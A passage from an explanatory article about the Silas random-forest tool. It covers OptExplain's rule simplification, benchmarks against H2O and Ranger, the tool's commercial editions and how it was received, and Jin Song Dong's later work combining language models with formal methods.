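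1. It deletes tests with low information gain from the rules.
2. It merges tests on the same feature, so "glucose > 100 and glucose > 130" becomes "glucose > 130".
3. It deletes rules with mixed leaves or from inaccurate trees. A rule's quality is one minus its leaf's entropy (scaled to between 0 and 1), multiplied by the tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag set.
4. It groups the remaining rules by their rounded class shares.
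5. It keeps the few rules in each group that cover the most training examples.

Only the merging step preserves the rules' exact meaning, and on the diabetes data it removed about 20% of the conditions by itself. Deleting a test makes a rule apply to inputs that never reached the original leaf. The shortened set predicts by adding up the weights of all the rules an input satisfies, where a rule's weight is the number of training examples in its leaf.

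Four settings control the deletions and the grouping, and OptExplain chooses them by particle swarm optimization. This method starts with a set of candidate settings, 20 by default, and repeatedly moves each one towards the best settings found so far. The score to maximize is:

ε × fidelity + (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(5 × (L/(m×n) − 1)))

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the explanation and the forest agree. L is the number of conditions, m the number of classes and n the number of features. The user chooses ε to weight fidelity against size. With two classes and eight features, as in the diabetes data, the size term is close to its maximum for a few conditions, falls to half at 16 and is almost zero by 32.

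For a diabetes forest of 100 trees, OptExplain cut 11,106 rules with 102,584 conditions down to six rules with one condition each. The explanation agreed with the forest on 92% of the test patients, and both were 80% accurate. The table applies it to the 40-year-old, assuming a diabetes pedigree score (a measure of family history) of 0.5:

| Condition | Class | Weight | Does the patient meet it? |
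|---|---|---|---|
| pedigree score ≤ 0.7 | negative | 30 | yes |
| glucose ≤ 130 | negative | 23 | no |
| glucose ≤ 157.5 | negative | 21 | yes |
| BMI > 28.7 | positive | 30 | yes |
| age > 27.5 | positive | 22 | yes |
| glucose > 122.5 | positive | 20 | yes |

The positive class wins 72 to 51. If glucose were 120 instead of 150, the negative class would win 74 to 52. A doctor could do this calculation on paper, which is impressive for a forest of this size.

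The 92% needs some caution, however. The test set had only 100 patients, and as Zhang and colleagues describe the method, the swarm chose its settings by their fidelity on that same test set. Some of the agreement may therefore be luck. Also, about two thirds of the patients in this dataset don't have diabetes, so an explanation that always predicted "negative" would probably agree with the forest more often than not.

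Zhang and colleagues also compared OptExplain with defragTrees, an earlier tool by Hara and Hayashi, on forests of 100 trees with a depth limit of 10. Each cell shows the fidelity and then the number of conditions, averaged over ten random splits of the data:

| Dataset | defragTrees | OptExplain, ε = 0.5 | OptExplain, ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 81.9%; 65.5 | 87.0%; 37.2 | 88.4%; 43.2 |
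| credit | 85.0%; 8.7 | 94.2%; 2.8 | 94.6%; 9.8 |
| diabetes | 74.8%; 14.2 | 85.8%; 4.0 | 88.3%; 8.3 |
| german | 69.8%; 5.4 | 87.3%; 19.0 | 88.7%; 50.2 |
| spambase | 91.7%; 82.0 | 91.6%; 22.0 | 92.9%; 40.6 |

With ε at 0.5, OptExplain gave smaller explanations on every dataset except german, where its explanation was more than three times as large but much more faithful. It isn't fast, averaging 1,949 seconds on the adult dataset, though defragTrees averaged 5,797.

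ProClass condenses the rules further into one profile per class. It weights each condition by the number of training examples for its rule, then uses Z3 to find the compatible set of conditions with the greatest total weight. This is the max-sat core again with different weights. On MNIST, the profiles give ranges for individual pixels, and Zhang and colleagues found the resulting digit pictures understandable. The diabetes profiles again show the problem of narrow cores. The negative profile requires more than 2 but at most 2.5 pregnancies, and the positive one requires an age above 33 but at most 33.5. The dataset records both as whole numbers, so no patient in it can fit either profile as printed.

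All the OptExplain experiments used forests from scikit-learn, a standard Python library, not Silas. The method should also work on Silas's forests, since both tools produce ordinary decision trees, but its results on Silas's largest models are unknown. High fidelity on test data also doesn't guarantee that a rule satisfied by the explanation holds for the forest. An explanation can agree with the forest on 92% of patients and still satisfy a safety rule that the forest violates.

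None of the papers on Silas or OptExplain tested the explanations on users. Zhang and colleagues write that practitioners can quickly pick out the salient values from a profile, but no practitioners took part. Izza and colleagues argue that the most general explanation is most likely to seem sensible to a person, but they measure only length, coverage and running time. A simple experiment would be to give doctors an explanation and ask them to predict the model's answer for new patients, or to find a fault planted in the model.

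## Speed, commercial release and reception

Bride and colleagues devoted much of the 2019 paper to performance, since checks and explanations are of little use if the model predicts badly or takes too long to train. They argue that a tool that runs on modest hardware saves money and energy, and also helps security because an organisation can keep its data on site instead of sending it to a cloud service.

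Dong and colleagues compared Silas with two other programs that train random forests. H2O is written in Java and can spread its work over many machines. Ranger is written in C++, like Silas, and is designed for data with very many features.

### The 2019 benchmarks

All the tests ran on one desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-7700 processor and 32 GB of memory. Bride and colleagues chose four public datasets from real applications, each with two classes and at least 50,000 rows:

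| Dataset | Task | Rows | Numeric features | Categorical features | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | spot bad buys at used-car auctions | 72,983 | 14 | 18 | 7:1 |
| Creditcard | spot fraudulent payments | 284,807 | 30 | 0 | 577:1 |
| Flight | predict delays | 10 million | 2 | 6 | 4:1 |
| Higgs | tell signs of the Higgs boson from background | 10.5 million | 28 | 0 | 1:1 |

Kick is the messiest of these. It has 149,271 missing values, and one of its categorical features takes 1,063 different values.

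Each tool trained forests of 100, 200, 400 and 800 trees. For each forest size, the group tried six leaf sizes between 1 and 256 examples, with either a depth limit of 64 or no limit. This gave 48 combinations per tool and dataset, each with a two-hour limit on training. The group used tenfold cross-validation on Kick and Creditcard, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. Flight and Higgs had separate test sets.

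On Kick, Silas and Ranger scored higher than H2O and took much less time. On Creditcard, Silas and H2O did slightly better than Ranger, and Silas was much faster than either. Silas had its clearest win on Flight, where it scored highest and was the only tool to train forests of 200 and 400 trees without crashing or running out of time. On Higgs, Ranger couldn't read the data, while Silas and H2O had similar scores with 100 trees and Silas was faster. Silas also had limits, as its plotted results stop at 400 trees on Flight and at 100 on Higgs.

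Silas's scores also varied less across combinations of settings, so a user can get a good model with less trial and error.

H2O slightly outperformed Silas under some settings on Creditcard and Higgs. Bride and colleagues attributed this to how the two tools search for thresholds on numeric features. Silas searches at a fixed resolution, while H2O adapts the resolution as it goes. For example, a tool that tries glucose thresholds only at multiples of 10 can never split patients at 127, even if that is the best place. An adaptive tool that has narrowed a branch to patients between 120 and 130 can try finer steps within that range. The explanation fits the results, since Creditcard and Higgs are the two datasets with only numeric features. The group planned to improve Silas's threshold search.

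However, the differences on Creditcard may not mean much. With a class ratio of 577 to 1, the dataset contains only about 490 frauds, so a small gap in ROC-AUC depends on how the tools rank a few hundred payments. A model with a high ROC-AUC can also still raise many false alarms, since flagging just 1% of the legitimate payments produces more than 2,800.

Every tool ran with its default settings except for the number of trees, leaf size and depth. An expert in H2O or Ranger might have got better results from them, for example by changing how they treat categorical features.

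The larger gap in the benchmarks is the lack of a comparison with XGBoost, a popular boosting tool. Bride and colleagues list it among existing implementations but don't test it, because they consider H2O and Ranger more relevant to Silas's random forests. Those two tools are a fair test of how well they implemented random forests. But someone making predictions from tabular data would probably have considered XGBoost first, and the benchmarks don't show whether Silas would have been a better choice.

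### Two rewrites

Silas didn't start out fast. The group wrote a first version in conventional object-oriented C++ and then recoded it twice. They measured all three versions on the flight data, along with the two competitors. Each cell gives the result for one million flights and then for ten million:

| Tool | Total time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silas, first version | 77.5; 804.4 | 3; 25.9 | 0.757; 0.802 |
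| Silas, first rewrite | 23.1; 281.1 | 0.6; 4.6 | 0.753; 0.796 |
| Silas, second rewrite | 16.8; 195.7 | 0.6; 4.3 | 0.752; 0.793 |
| H2O | 61.2; 1,216 | 5.1; 12.6 | 0.744; 0.772 |
| Ranger | 62.9; 1,195.9 | 3.1; 30 | 0.722; 0.741 |

The total time covers loading the data, training, testing and scoring. The first version of Silas was slower than both competitors on one million flights but faster than both on ten million, where it needed twice as much memory as H2O.

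Most of the improvement came with the first rewrite. The group had struggled to run the original code safely on several processor cores at once, since one part of an object-oriented program can change data that another part is using. They rebuilt the program mainly from pure functions. A pure function's result depends only on its inputs, and running it changes nothing else, so many cores can run such functions at once without interfering with each other. The compiler works out in advance how the functions fit together, which avoids extra work while the program runs.

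The first rewrite also changed how Silas stores a table. A conventional database keeps each row together, so a flight's departure time sits next to its airline and airport. But to find the best threshold for departure time, a tree learner uses only the departure times of all the flights. Silas now stores each column together, so these values are side by side in memory. The second rewrite went further and organised the code around the layout of the data, to fit more information into the processor's cache, a small and very fast memory.

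Over the two rewrites, Silas became about four times as fast on ten million flights and used a sixth of the memory, but its ROC-AUC fell slightly, from 0.802 to 0.793. Most users would probably accept that loss, especially as the final version still scored 0.021 higher than H2O. Bride and colleagues don't explain the loss, and they leave out the number of trees and the leaf size for these runs, which anyone trying to repeat them would need.

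Silas's lead grows with the size of the data. It was 3.6 times as fast as H2O on one million flights and 6.2 times as fast on ten million. Bride and colleagues calculate that the average training time should grow in proportion to

t × √m × N × log N

for t trees, m features and N rows. Going from one million rows to ten million should then take 11.7 times as long. The measured figure for Silas is 11.6, a remarkably close match. H2O took almost 20 times as long, and Ranger 19 times. Ranger may have suffered from a lack of memory, since it peaked at 30 GB on a machine with 32, but H2O had plenty left.

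The formula is reasonable, but its published proof mistakenly assumes that an average tree has about log N leaves. That would be around 20 for a million flights, far below the 32,000 in the trees that Zhang and colleagues describe. The usual argument gives the same formula, because a balanced tree has about log N levels and the learner goes through all N rows once per level.

### The company and its editions

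Dependable Intelligence Pty Ltd, a Brisbane company, offered Silas and its documentation on its website. The 2019 paper lists the company as Jie Dong's affiliation. Readers could download an education version, but it lacked the graphical interface and graphical output, so anyone who wanted to recreate the charts from Model Insight and Prediction Insight had to contact the group.

Dong's slides from 2019 distinguish two editions, "Silas Edu" and "Silas Pro", and compare their memory use with that of other tools:

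| Rows | Python | H2O | Silas Edu | Silas Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 GB | 5 GB | 4 GB | 1.4 GB |
| 10 million | crash | 25 GB | 20 GB | 9.8 GB |

R, a language for statistics, and Spark, a system for processing large datasets, crashed on both. Dong also says Silas Pro trains 6.3 times as fast as the best competing tools, which is close to the paper's result for ten million flights.

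The slides' memory figures match the paper less closely. For ten million rows, Bride and colleagues measured 12.6 GB for H2O and 4.3 GB for Silas, about half the slides' figures for H2O and Silas Pro. The slides may describe a different dataset or an earlier version, since they don't name either. In both sources, Silas needs well under half as much memory as H2O. But the Edu edition uses two to three times as much as Pro, and the paper doesn't say which edition it benchmarked, so an outsider who downloaded the free edition might not have been able to reproduce the results.

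Dong ended the talk with a call for collaborators. He had also listed trusted machine learning among his projects for 2017 to 2022. Some other projects on the list had budgets of $7 million or more, but he gave no figure for this one.

Later descriptions of Silas differ in tone. Dong's National University of Singapore staff profile, *Dong Jin Song*, describes him as a co-founder of Silas, and Silas as a "commercialised" system with more than 50,000 downloads. On his website, Hóu calls it a "garage project" that he works on with friends. He may be joking, since the same page offers his sketches for A$500,000 and up. The descriptions could also both be true, because academics can sell software they develop in their spare time.

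The download figure is hard to interpret because the profile doesn't specify a period or an edition, and one person can download a program many times. For PAT, Dong's older verification system, the same profile gives the number of registered users, which is a better measure of use. Even 50,000 real downloads wouldn't show how many people trained a model, or how many of those people ran Model Audit.

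The product descriptions also go beyond the published evidence. *What is Silas?* advertises a toolkit for classification, regression (predicting a number, such as a price), segmentation and anomaly detection, and adds that Silas can run on high-performance clusters. The 2019 benchmarks cover only two-class classification on a single desktop. Bride and colleagues wrote that they hadn't yet studied how to make regression more transparent.

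No customer, sales figure or company filing has been found, and it's unclear whether the company still distributes the software. The claims about downloads, commercialisation, speed and memory use come only from the makers, although the 2019 paper describes its speed and memory tests in enough detail for others to repeat most of them.

### Publication and outside use

The strongest outside endorsement of Silas is the August 2021 article in *Expert Systems with Applications*, which is a peer-reviewed journal. Reviewers usually judge whether the methods and conclusions make sense, but they seldom rerun the benchmarks.

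The article has 18 pages and two new co-authors, Cheng-Hao Cai and Jing Sun. The 2019 abstract is mostly about the verification and explanation modules, with a sentence on performance at the end. In the journal version, Bride and colleagues begin with performance and present the logical features as a showcase of "potential capabilities". In 2019 they described Silas's predictions as on par with those of the leading tools of its kind, but by 2021 they credited "several customised algorithms" with better predictions than the state of the art, in much less time.

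People close to the project produced the clearest follow-up work, OptExplain and the violation search by Wang and colleagues. The most specific criticism, about Model Insight's sampling, also came from the OptExplain team. That team published its code. Because OptExplain used scikit-learn's forests, it was useful to people who had never installed Silas, but the follow-up therefore did little to test Silas itself.

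No independent replication of the benchmarks has surfaced, nor has a detailed outside critique or a published account of an organisation using Silas for real decisions. Such uses may exist, as companies often keep them private. For now, the evidence for Silas's speed comes from tests by its own developers, some of whom had a commercial interest in the result.

### Dong's later work

Dong has since turned to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In August 2025 he gave a talk at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology about programs that these models write. He argued that the models produce code easily, but without any guarantee that it's correct. The university's announcement of the talk, *Trusted AI and Reasoning Beyond LLM* (2025), mentions Silas only in his biography.

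Dong's first proposal was to guide the language model with the program refinement calculus, a set of rules for turning a specification into a program in small steps that each preserve correctness. For example, suppose the program must find the whole-number square root r of a number n, so that r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². It can start with r = 0, which satisfies r² ≤ n for any n that isn't negative. The next step adds a loop that increases r by 1 as long as (r + 1)² ≤ n. Each increase keeps r² ≤ n true, and the loop stops only once n < (r + 1)². For n = 10, it stops at r = 3. Software can check each step. Dong calls the calculus a "formal chain of thought" for the model, and he also uses it to verify the finished code.

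The rest of the talk covered agents that combine language models with formal methods to help design systems. It also covered planning and strategy. Dong considered the language models of the time weak at both and argued that they needed formal reasoning techniques.

Two of Silas's ideas reappear in the newer approach. The user states in logic what a correct result looks like, and the method either builds the result to fit, much as Enforcement Learning does, or checks it afterwards, much as Model Audit does. Silas proves properties of the learned model itself, whereas the newer approach proves properties only of the language model's output. The language model may make any number of mistakes as long as the checks catch them, so nobody has to verify an enormous neural network. But this works only where the output is something like a program, with a specification to check it against. A prediction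 that a patient has diabetes has no such specification, so this approach can't replace Silas's checks on a classifier.

The National University of Singapore profile lists eleven selected papers from 2026, and none has decision trees in its title. Several continue to combine language models with formal methods. *Towards LLM Agent for Formal Model Synthesis and Fixing* is about using a language model to write and repair the mathematical models that verification tools analyse. *MaCTG*, on automatic programming by several cooperating agents, appears to reunite Dong with Hóu, Cai and Sun from the Silas journal article. *MINES* is closer to Silas's focus on explanation. It looks for anomalies in web services using invariants, conditions that always hold in normal operation, so a broken condition can also explain the alarm.

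*ADARULE* addresses the difficulty of writing rules, which any Silas user would face. It uses a language model to translate ordinary sentences into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". Silas's rules concern a single input and don't involve time, but a similar translator could spare a doctor from learning Silas's formula language. She would still have to check the translation for mistakes.
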